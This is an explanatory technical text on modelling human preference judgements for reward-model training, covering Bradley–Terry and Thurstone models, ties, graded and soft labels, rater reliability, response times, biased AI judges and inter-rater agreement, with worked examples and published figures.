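The classifier estimates how often a response wins against its opponents. If the opponents for a prompt are drawn at random from one pool, a better response wins more often, so the scores are in the correct order, but the gaps between them are wrong. Suppose half the pool has a true score of 2 and half a score of 0. The better responses win 69% of their comparisons and the others 31%, a difference of 1.60 in log-odds. The true gap is 2, so applying σ to the estimated gap would give a preference probability of 0.83 instead of 0.88.

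If opponents aren't random, the classifier can even rank responses in the wrong order. A response with a true score of 2 that always meets opponents scoring 3 wins 27% of the time. One with a true score of 1 that always meets opponents scoring 0 wins 73% of the time, so the classifier would rank the weaker response higher. The Bradley–Terry loss avoids this mistake because it takes the opponent's score into account.

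Sun and colleagues also prove a convergence rate for the Bradley–Terry loss, which they describe as the first for neural reward models. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the true reward is a smooth function of d fixed features, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. The error in the predicted probabilities, measured by a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a cap on extreme values, then shrinks with the number of pairs n roughly as

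n^(−(1 + a)s / ((1 + a)s + d)),

ignoring logarithms. Here s measures the smoothness of the reward, and a, between 0 and 1, is larger when near-unanimous pairs are rarer.

The theorem shows that the method works with enough data, but the bound shrinks extremely slowly because there are so many features. With s = 2, a = 1 and the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, halving the bound would take about 2¹⁰²⁵ times as many pairs. Reward models succeed with far less data, presumably because real rewards depend on the features in much simpler ways than the theorem allows. Gaps are also harder to estimate than probabilities when raters nearly agree. Near a probability of 0.99, an error of 0.005 in the probability produces an error of about 0.5 in the gap. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing responses of fairly similar quality.

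Sun and colleagues did more than 12,000 training runs. They generated responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning). They treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth and used them to simulate labels. They labeled the better response as preferred with probability σ(bD), where D is the difference between the two true scores, and varied b so that between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong. The reward models they trained were small networks or decision trees that used fixed features from Gemma 2B. They evaluated each one by the true score of the response it picked out of 500.

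The classifiers usually did better than the Bradley–Terry model. With b fixed at 1, they did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. Their performance also dropped less as label quality fell. The Bradley–Terry model did better only when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

This result is surprising because the simulated labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the Bradley–Terry loss would recover the true scores, and the classifier could at best rank the responses equally well. The Bradley–Terry loss's weaker performance must therefore come from limited data or from the way the small networks trained, and it might not carry over to large reward models whose features change during training. Picking the best response also depends on the order of the top responses and not on the size of the gaps between scores, where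 the classifier is at a disadvantage.

In the same runs, comparing responses to different prompts gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were of similar quality. Sun and colleagues explain that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in score, so annotators make fewer mistakes. In their simplified model, increasing the variance of the scores tenfold raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 84%. This is in tension with their earlier recommendation to compare responses of similar quality, because large score differences give reliable labels but poor estimates of the size of the difference.

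The benefit would probably be smaller with human raters than in the simulation, where the annotator compared responses to different prompts by subtracting their scores. People may have no common scale for a poem and a piece of code, so they might agree less often than σ(bD) implies.

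## How are raters' judgements turned into a probability model?

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from a simple model of a rater who perceives the quality of each response with some error. A different model of the rater gives a different formula and therefore a different loss. The same approach works for raters who declare ties, grade how strongly they prefer a response, or make careless mistakes.

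### Noisy utilities

Suppose each response has a true utility r that is the same for every rater. A rater who reads response i perceives rᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random error, and picks the response with the higher perceived utility. Economists call this a random-utility model. The rater picks the first response when ε₂ − ε₁ < Δ, where Δ = r₁ − r₂, so the preference probability η depends only on Δ and the distribution of the errors.

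The Bradley–Terry model follows if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Fix the first error at e and write t for exp(−e). The probability that the second error is below Δ + e is then exp(−exp(−Δ − e)), which equals exp(−t exp(−Δ)). When e has a Gumbel distribution, t has the density exp(−t) on the positive numbers. Averaging over t from 0 to infinity gives

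η = ∫ exp(−t) exp(−t exp(−Δ)) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = σ(Δ).

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model with Gaussian errors in 1927. If the errors are independent, each with standard deviation s, their difference has standard deviation s√2, and η = Φ(Δ/(s√2)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

The two models are hard to tell apart from raters' choices alone. When s is about 1.2, their curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. In the earlier example, where raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 89%. Detecting that difference would take about 4,000 comparisons of A with C.

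The models differ more when the gap is large. At a gap of 6, the weaker response wins about once in 400 comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model and once in 4,700 under Thurstone's. If a rater mislabels such a pair, the gradient that reduces the gap has a magnitude of 1.0 under the Bradley–Terry loss and 2.2 under Thurstone's. The Bradley–Terry loss is therefore less sensitive to labelling mistakes.

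The usual versions of both models assume that the errors on the two responses are independent and equally large. But a rater who misreads the prompt may misjudge both responses in the same direction, and the shared part of the error cancels when the two are compared. Thurstone's general model allows for such correlated errors. With s = 1 and a gap of 0.5, independent errors give η = 0.64, while errors with a correlation of 0.5 give η = 0.69. A reward model that assumes independent errors would therefore overstate the utility gap between two responses that share most of their content. Both models also treat all disagreement as error around a common utility, although raters may want different things.

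### Ties

Neither model allows for ties, because two perceived utilities are almost never exactly equal. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold α, so that a rater names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than α. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning: some raters' perception is not sharp enough to detect small differences. The probabilities are

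P(first wins) = σ(Δ − α) and P(second wins) = σ(−Δ − α),

and the remainder is the probability of a tie. With α as the margin, the first expression is the one in the margin loss, and the 46% left unassigned in the earlier example is the probability of a tie. A developer who trains with a margin but discards ties is therefore using only part of this model's likelihood.

Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970 that keeps the odds of a win against a loss at exp(Δ), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

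P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ) + 2ν exp(−Δ/2)) and P(tie) = 2ν exp(−Δ/2) × P(first wins).

Chen and colleagues set α to log 3 and ν to 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. The table uses these values and a true gap of 2. Its last two columns show the gap the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would recover if a developer dropped the ties or counted each tie as half a vote for each side.

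| Model | First wins | Tie | Second wins | Gap without ties | Gap with half votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Davidson | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Dropping ties doesn't distort the estimated gap between two responses if raters follow Davidson's model, but it exaggerates the gap if they follow the Rao–Kupper model. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response shrinks the gap under both models. Both methods rank the responses correctly under either model.

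Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence, scored them with an automatic metric, and treated the best and worst as a clear preference and the two closest in score as a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better version as the winner, made the policies worse. The two new losses treated the same pairs as ties and avoided this decline, and adding ties kept policies closer to the reference model. Because automatic scores determined the ties, the experiment doesn't show which model better describes human raters.

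### Graded answers

In many datasets, raters record how much better one response is than the other. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that the Rao–Kupper model is an ordered logit with two symmetric thresholds. Adding thresholds gives a model of these graded answers.

Suppose a rater perceives a difference of Δ plus logistic noise, and answers "much better" if it is above 2, "slightly better" between 0.5 and 2, "about the same" between −0.5 and 0.5, and so on symmetrically. The probability that the perceived difference exceeds a threshold ζ is σ(Δ − ζ). The probability of each answer is the difference between two such terms:

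P(answer between thresholds a and b) = σ(Δ − a) − σ(Δ − b).

For a gap of 0.8, the probability of "slightly better" is σ(0.3) − σ(−1.2) = 0.574 − 0.231 = 0.343. The loss for that label is −log 0.343 ≈ 1.07. For each label, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the gap Δ is 1 − σ(Δ − a) − σ(Δ − b).

| Answer | Perceived difference | Probability at Δ = 0.8 | Loss | Push on the gap |
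|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | above 2 | 0.23 | 1.46 | +0.77 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 0.34 | 1.07 | +0.19 |
| About the same | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.55 | −0.36 |
| Slightly worse | −2 to −0.5 | 0.16 | 1.85 | −0.73 |
| Much worse | below −2 | 0.06 | 2.86 | −0.94 |

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, every label in favour of the first response pushes this gap up by 0.31. With graded labels, "much better" pushes it up more and "slightly better" less. The push from "slightly better" falls to zero at a gap of 1.25, halfway between that label's thresholds, and reverses beyond that, so a single mild preference no longer drives the gap towards infinity. If a rater who had to pick a winner would go by the sign of the same perceived difference, η is still σ(0.8) = 0.69.

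### Grades as soft labels

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use a simpler method without thresholds. They turn each answer into a number Z between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better", and minimise

−Z log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) log σ(−Δ).

Liu and colleagues assume that the average of Z over raters equals η. Because the loss is linear in Z, its expected value and the best gap are then the same as for win-or-lose labels. But graded labels vary less. If η is 0.8, a win-or-lose label has a variance of 0.16. If raters instead answer "better" 60% of the time and "the same" 40% of the time, the average is still 0.8 but the variance is only 0.06. They prove that finer grades lower the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise.

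The argument assumes that the average label equals η, which may not be true of ordinary raters. If everyone finds the first response slightly better, η is 1 but the average label is 0.75. In the threshold example, scoring the five answers 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 gives an average of 0.63, compared with a true η of 0.69. The soft-label loss would then be lowest at a gap of 0.55 instead of 0.8. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. That would give the label a definite meaning, but raters would have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own.

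Their experiments don't test the assumption, because they drew the labels from an existing 27-billion-parameter reward model's probabilities, in a way that made the averages correct. They trained two small models on Skywork's 80,000 pairs, with five runs for each type of label. With Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% with two grades to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. With Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 82.4% with two grades to 85.8% with three and stayed there with five. Accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs changed by less than half a percentage point. In these experiments, unbiased graded labels therefore helped mainly on data unlike the training set.

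In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Accuracy showed no consistent trend until every pair was a tie, when the models learned nothing useful. The predicted probabilities changed much more. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, Gemma's average log loss against the simulated probabilities fell from 6.48 to 0.60, evidently because ties stopped the model from learning extreme gaps between rewards.

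### Learning the thresholds

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fits the ordered-threshold model to human grades. The network learns the thresholds together with the scores, so nobody has to decide in advance how large a score gap "slightly better" implies. The main version requires the thresholds to be symmetric around zero. This symmetry follows if swapping the two responses only reverses a rater's answer, an assumption that would fail if raters favoured whichever response came first.

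Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls between the correct thresholds, scaling up all scores and thresholds together keeps lowering the loss. They therefore penalize the squared thresholds. This penalty keeps the scores finite, but it also affects their scale, so σ(Δ) need not match η even if the threshold model is right.

They trained three models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose raters use a seven-point scale. They compared learned thresholds with three methods that set preference strengths by hand and use them as margins, loss weights or soft labels. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

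| Training data and model | Margins | Weights | Soft labels | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr 7B | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral 7B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr 7B | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

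Learned thresholds had the highest average over the six rows, 78.5 against 76.8 for weights, but scored highest in only three. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the advantage is plausible but not firmly established.

The threshold model also predicts the grade itself. On 448 new HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues added thresholds to the other models after training, and the best of these reached 16.1% and 48.7%. They conclude that the scores and thresholds must be learned together. However, they fitted the added thresholds on pairs that the reward models had been trained on, where score gaps are probably larger than on new pairs. Fitting them on held-out pairs would have made the comparison fairer.

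The paper also reports that misordered pairs in RewardBench had an average gap of 3.8 with the plain Bradley–Terry loss and 0.5 with learned thresholds. The number of errors fell from 433 to 282, which is a real improvement. The smaller gaps are harder to interpret because the penalty on thresholds shrinks all gaps, including those for correctly ordered pairs.

### Answers on a continuous scale

A rater can also place a slider anywhere from −1, for strongly preferring the second response, to 1, for strongly preferring the first. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, cover such data with one formula. The user chooses a distribution f, which describes the answers people would give for two equally good responses. The probability of an answer c is then proportional to f(c) exp(cΔ), so a positive gap shifts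 answers towards 1. The loss is

log E[exp(cΔ)] − cΔ,

where the average E is over answers drawn from f. The loss is convex in Δ, and the best gap is the one at which the model's average answer equals the raters' average answer.

If f is uniform between −1 and 1 and the average answer is 0.25, the best gap is about 0.78. Integrating over the positive answers gives the probability that a rater leans towards the first response as σ(Δ), or 0.69 here. This is the usual link between gaps and preference probabilities. If the only possible answers are −1 and 1, the probability is σ(2Δ), which is the Bradley–Terry model with scores half as large. With a standard Gaussian f on an unlimited scale, the loss is half the squared error between Δ and c, up to a constant.

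Fageot and colleagues assume a Gaussian prior on the scores and prove that when an item does better in its comparisons, its score can only rise. If answers are bounded, one new comparison, such as an accidental click, can change the scores by only a limited amount. Their simulations illustrate these properties. The video-recommendation project Tournesol uses the model to score videos.

The proofs give every item its own score, but responses in a neural network share weights, so training on one comparison can affect scores in unintended ways. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, fine-tuned six Llama models and found that a training step sometimes lowered the score of the response the rater had chosen. They prove a weaker guarantee that, near a well-behaved minimum of the loss, adding a clear preference with a very small weight does not reduce the score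 gap in favour of the preferred response.

### A distribution of ratings for each response

The random-utility models above fix the shape of the error in advance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead has the network learn a distribution for each response. A language model is given the response, and its next-word probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 are used as the distribution over ratings. The probability that the first response wins is the probability that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn independently from the other's. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability for the chosen response.

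A wide rating distribution could represent uncertainty or disagreement, but pairwise labels alone don't determine which response has it. Suppose 69% of raters prefer the first response. The model can match this by always rating the second response 5 and rating the first 9 with probability 0.69 and 1 with probability 0.31. It could match it equally well by fixing the first response's rating at 5 and spreading out the second's. The paper addresses this by labelling some responses as good, normal or bad and guiding their ratings into the ranges 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3, respectively.

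On the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing this loss with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. In a role-play test with a 7-billion-parameter model, quality labels raised the overall score from 68.1 to 70.2, compared with 66.3 for the Bradley–Terry loss. The quality labels contain information that the Bradley–Terry model was not trained on, so only the first comparison isolates the effect of the loss.

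### Unreliable raters

Everything so far treats raters as interchangeable. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic model of raters who differ in reliability. It assumes that each item has a hidden correct answer and that each rater's probability of giving a particular answer depends only on which answer is correct. The model can therefore represent a rater who is biased towards the first of two responses, for example one who chooses the first 90% of the time when it is better and 30% of the time when the second is better.

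The correct answers are unknown, so the fitting procedure estimates them from the votes, often starting with the majority, then estimates each rater's error rates from those answers, and repeats both steps. If a rater is right with probability q whichever response is better, their vote has a weight of log(q/(1 − q)). Suppose two raters with q = 0.6 choose the first response and one with q = 0.9 chooses the second. Their votes have weights of 0.41, 0.41 and 2.20. If both responses were equally likely to be better before the vote, the probability that the first is better is now only 0.2, even though most raters chose it.

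The Dawid–Skene model treats every disagreement as somebody's mistake, which is unsuitable when careful raters legitimately split 69 to 31. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen, Paul Bennett and colleagues introduced in 2013, combines rater reliability with the Bradley–Terry model. Rater k reports a preference drawn from the Bradley–Terry model with probability q_k and reverses it otherwise:

P(rater k chooses the first) = q_k σ(Δ) + (1 − q_k) σ(−Δ).

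This is the correction for flipped labels from the previous section, with a separate error rate for each rater. At a gap of 0.8, one vote has the following effect:

| Rater's reliability q | Probability of choosing the first | Push from a vote for the first | Push from a vote for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.69 | +0.31 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | +0.26 | −0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | +0.08 | −0.09 |
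| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | −0.33 | +0.21 |

A vote from a rater with q = 0.6 thus has about a quarter of the effect of a perfectly reliable rater's vote if it favours the first response, and about an eighth if it favours the second. A rater who guesses has no effect, and if a rater usually reverses the answer, each vote counts as evidence for the other response. As in the correction for flipped labels, an imperfect rater's vote against a large gap has little influence. For a vote against a gap of 4, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.12 if q is 0.9, compared with 0.98 if the rater is perfectly reliable.

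To estimate q_k, a developer needs rater identifiers and enough judgements from each rater on pairs that other data help to predict. The developer must also assume that most raters are reliable, because reversing the sign of every gap and replacing each q_k with 1 − q_k fits the data equally well. Even then, a careful rater with unusual tastes can look careless in the estimates.

### Response times

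People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions, explains why. Evidence accumulates as a random walk that drifts at a rate v, the difference in utility, and the rater chooses the first response if the walk reaches b before −b, and the second otherwise. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note that the first response then wins with probability σ(2bv), so the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The average decision time is (b/v) tanh(bv). With b = 1, a decision takes 0.95 time units on average when the preferred response wins 69% of the time, and 0.48 when it wins 98% of the time. The same recorded choice can therefore reflect a small or a large difference in utility.

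The difficulty is that time also depends on the rater and the length of the text. *ResponseRank* handles this by using only the order of response times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater. Suppose a rater made two choices and the faster one has a gap of Δ₁ in favour of its winner and the slower one a gap of Δ₂. The loss is the negative logarithm of

[exp(Δ₁) / (exp(Δ₁) + exp(Δ₂) + 1)] × [exp(Δ₂) / (exp(Δ₂) + 1)].

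The first factor is higher when the faster choice has a larger gap. The second is σ(Δ₂), so a group with a single comparison has the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched the Bradley–Terry loss with 61% to 83% of the data. It did poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model answers. The workers also had to grade and justify their choices, which may have hidden the link between response time and preference strength. Using the workers' own "slight" and "clear" labels instead raised the score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

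The useful signal was agreement among the four raters who judged each pair, and using it raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points. This is less surprising than a gain from response times would be, because the share of the four raters who choose a response is already a rough estimate of η. Measuring agreement also requires four judgements per pair, while recording response times takes almost no extra effort.

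Echenique and colleagues use response times to estimate the average utility difference among anonymous raters with different preferences. Their estimator corrected a bias that choices alone could not remove, but they tested it on simulated data and on choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines choices and response times in a loss designed so that small errors in the timing model don't bias the reward. The evidence is still weak for comparisons of long AI responses, because reading time could easily exceed the time spent deciding.

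### AI judges

Many developers replace some human raters with a language model that acts as a judge. An AI judge can label far more pairs, but its errors may be systematic, so more labels don't average them out. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, model this by adding a bias term B to the human gap:

P(judge chooses the first) = σ(Δ + B).

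Suppose the judge adds 0.5 in favour of the longer response. On a pair where 69% of people prefer the first response (Δ = 0.8), the judge chooses it 79% of the time if it is longer and 57% of the time if it is shorter. A reward model that can detect length and trains only on these labels will learn to give longer responses an extra 0.5. It would fit the labels perfectly, and only a comparison with people's preferences would reveal the error.

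A judge that is calibrated overall can still pass its errors on to the reward model. Suppose the judge gives the first response a 70% chance on two equally common kinds of pairs, but people prefer the first response 80% of the time on one kind and 60% on the other. The judge is calibrated on this population because its probabilities match human choices on average. A reward model trained on those probabilities will learn 70% for both kinds, even if it can tell them apart. If the developer selects mostly pairs of the second kind for labelling, the judge is no longer calibrated even on average. Du and colleagues show more generally that choosing which pairs to label can expose biases that cancelled out in the original data.

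Du and colleagues correct for the judge's bias by fitting it together with the human reward. Human labels inform only the reward, while judge labels inform the sum of the reward and the bias. The reward and the bias can be separated only if they vary differently across pairs. If the better response is also the longer one in every pair, for example, the judge's labels can't show whether the judge responds to quality or to length. Du and colleagues therefore select pairs that remain informative about human preferences after allowing for the bias, prioritising errors that would most affect the final policy.

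They tested this selection method on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, using 17 AI judges, 15 labelling budgets and 15 random splits of the data. It reduced a proxy for policy regret by an average of 29.1% compared with a method that ignored the overlap between reward and bias, and it also predicted held-out human preferences better. The correction works only for biases that the model's features can represent. Du and colleagues show that errors in learning those features from past data can cancel or reverse the advantage.

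## How reliable are the raters, and how is their agreement measured?

The statistical models in the previous section try to separate raters' errors from their preferences. A simpler first step is to give some pairs to several raters and count how often they agree. The agreement rate also helps show how accurate a reward model can be when developers test it against human labels.

### Agreement beyond chance

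Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same response. Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Ben chose the first | Ben chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Ana chose the first | 40 | 20 |
| Ana chose the second | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 70 pairs, but some of that is luck. Ana chose the first response 60% of the time and Ben 50%. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose the first on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and the second on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so they would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

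κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels differ. Ana and Ben's pool holds 110 labels for the first response and 90 for the second, so that probability is 2 × 110 × 90 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.497, and α = 1 − 0.3/0.497 ≈ 0.40. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if each judged only some of the pairs. Both statistics have weighted versions for graded answers, in which "much better" against "much worse" counts as a larger disagreement than "better" against "slightly better".

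Kappa can mislead when nearly every answer is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. The data can't show whether the two would have spotted the same bad items.

This problem rarely arises when the responses in each pair are shown in random order, because raters then choose each position about half the time. Chance agreement is therefore about one half, and kappa is about twice the raw agreement minus 1.

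### Agreement and the accuracy ceiling

Suppose raters are drawn independently from the population, and each chooses the first response in a pair with probability η. Two raters both choose the first response with probability η² and both choose the second with probability (1 − η)², so the expected agreement rate is the average of η² + (1 − η)² over response pairs.

Even a perfect model's predictions don't match the labels from the minority of raters on each pair, so a model's maximum accuracy against single labels is the average of max(η, 1 − η). If η is 0.8 on every pair, two raters agree 68% of the time, but the accuracy ceiling is 80%. The ceiling is higher because the best model always predicts the majority preference, while a second rater sometimes has the minority preference.

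The agreement rate bounds the ceiling but doesn't determine it. If d = |2η − 1| is the majority's lead on a pair, the agreement on that pair is (1 + d²)/2 and the ceiling is (1 + d)/2. The agreement rate fixes the average of d², but the average of d can be anywhere between that value and its square root. An agreement rate of R therefore puts the ceiling between R and (1 + √(2R − 1))/2. The ceiling is highest when the majority's lead is the same on every pair and lowest when each pair is either unanimous or evenly split. For example, if 36% of pairs are unanimous and 64% are evenly split, the agreement rate is again 68%, but the ceiling is also 68%.

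*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labelers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That rate implies that the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting a labeler's choice is between 73% and 84%. The reward models predicted those labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy, so they could have been anywhere from almost at this ceiling to 11 points below it.

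*TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, converts an agreement rate of 71.7% into a ceiling of about 84%. The calculation uses three possible answers and assumes that annotators make errors at the same rate on every item, which gives the highest ceiling compatible with the agreement rate. As a check, the paper notes that its model correctly predicts how often all three annotators agree, about 59%. But this can't confirm the assumption. If annotators were unanimous on 48% of items, split evenly between two answers on 39%, and split evenly among three on 13%, both rates would be the same but the ceiling would be only 72%.

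Several labels per pair give better information, but having only a few can make raters seem to agree more than they do. If three raters judge a pair on which opinion is evenly divided, the larger side contains 75% of the labels on average, so the apparent accuracy ceiling is 75% when the true one is 50%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one and testing the classifier on the other. If a classifier beats the estimated ceiling, the paper treats this as a sign of a bad estimate, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures. The study concerns emotion labels, but the same method would work for preferences.

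The ceiling also depends on how developers make the test labels. With η = 0.8, the majority of three raters prefers the first response 90% of the time, so the ceiling against majority labels is 90% instead of 80%.

### Published agreement rates

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI effort to train a model on comparisons of summaries, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The rate depended heavily on which summaries they were comparing. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also hired labelers who took no screening test and supplied no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened labelers.

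Bai and colleagues found lower agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on chat responses. They let the crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves and selected them for writing quality, without filtering on agreement.

Recent studies show that harder tasks and more expert raters don't necessarily change the agreement rate much. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues asked professionals to compare work products from their own occupations, such as legal documents and spreadsheets. Each comparison took over an hour on average, yet agreement was 70.8%, with a tie against a clear choice counting as half an agreement. Two graders who guessed win, tie or loss with equal probability would score 56%. In *TaP* (2025), agreement among human annotators was close to 80% on 300 pairs of responses from two language models.

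In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs. The researchers excluded the person who agreed least with the others, which almost automatically raises agreement, and the remaining five had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another preferred one response, so much of the disagreement was about whether the responses differed enough to matter. When both people preferred a response, the average kappa was 0.68.

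MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several raters per pair. *ResponseRank* reports that each MultiPref pair has two judgements from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the unfiltered individual judgements in both datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of the same name that drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions.

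| Study | Task | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Summaries | Freelance labelers | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Answers to user prompts | About 40 contractors | 72.6% |
| Bai and colleagues | Chat responses, about 320 pairs | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work, 220 tasks | Three experts per AI work product | 70.8%, ties as half |
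| *TaP* | 300 pairs of responses | Human annotators | Nearly 80% |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | 120 pairs of answers | Five, after excluding one | α = 0.47 |
| Zhang and colleagues, on MultiPref | About 10,000 pairs of responses | Four per pair | Weighted κ = 0.27 |
| Zhang and colleagues, on HelpSteer2 | About 12,000 pairs of responses | Three to five per pair | Weighted κ = 0.39 |
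| Wang and colleagues | 40,476 pairs of responses | The closest three of three to five per pair | Weighted κ = 0.89 |

The last row isn't comparable with the two above it. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements on each pair that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. They attribute the high kappa to strict recruitment and quality control as well as this filtering, but filtering alone can raise kappa a great deal. If five raters each chose a side by tossing a coin, at least three would always choose the same side, so the three judgements that agreed most would be unanimous and kappa would be 1. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer3's six-point scale, since raters who choose the same side can still give different grades.

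This filtering also changes what a reward model learns. If 80% of the population prefers the first response and a developer keeps the three most similar of five raters' choices, the resulting label favours the first response 94% of the time. A model that fits those labels perfectly will predict 94%, which is overconfident because an individual rater has only an 80% chance of preferring that response.

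Zhang and colleagues also report that raters disagreed substantially on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Such figures depend on how many raters judge each pair. With η = 0.8, two raters disagree on 32% of pairs, but four raters are not unanimous on 59%.

Researchers often judge an AI grader by comparing how often it agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. The GDPval grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than experts agreed with each other. The best possible grader would probably have agreed with experts more often than they agreed with each other, because it would always predict the most likely verdict. In *TaP*, language models agreed with people up to 90% of the time, which is higher than the human rate. This doesn't make the models better judges than people, since a model that only reproduced majority opinion could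 achieve the same result.

### Repeat judgements

When the same rater compares the same two responses twice, differences between people don't affect the agreement rate. If the rater independently chooses the first response with probability q each time, the two answers match with probability q² + (1 − q)².

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, generated with and without access to personal information. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their first ratings. They preferred the same answer on 51 of 75 pairs (68%), counting a change to "about the same" as a mismatch. The rate was 74% when the first rating had been "much better" and 59% when it had been "slightly better". The researchers concluded that slight preferences were too unreliable and left them out of their main experiments, but with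 so few pairs, the difference between 74% and 59% could easily be due to chance.

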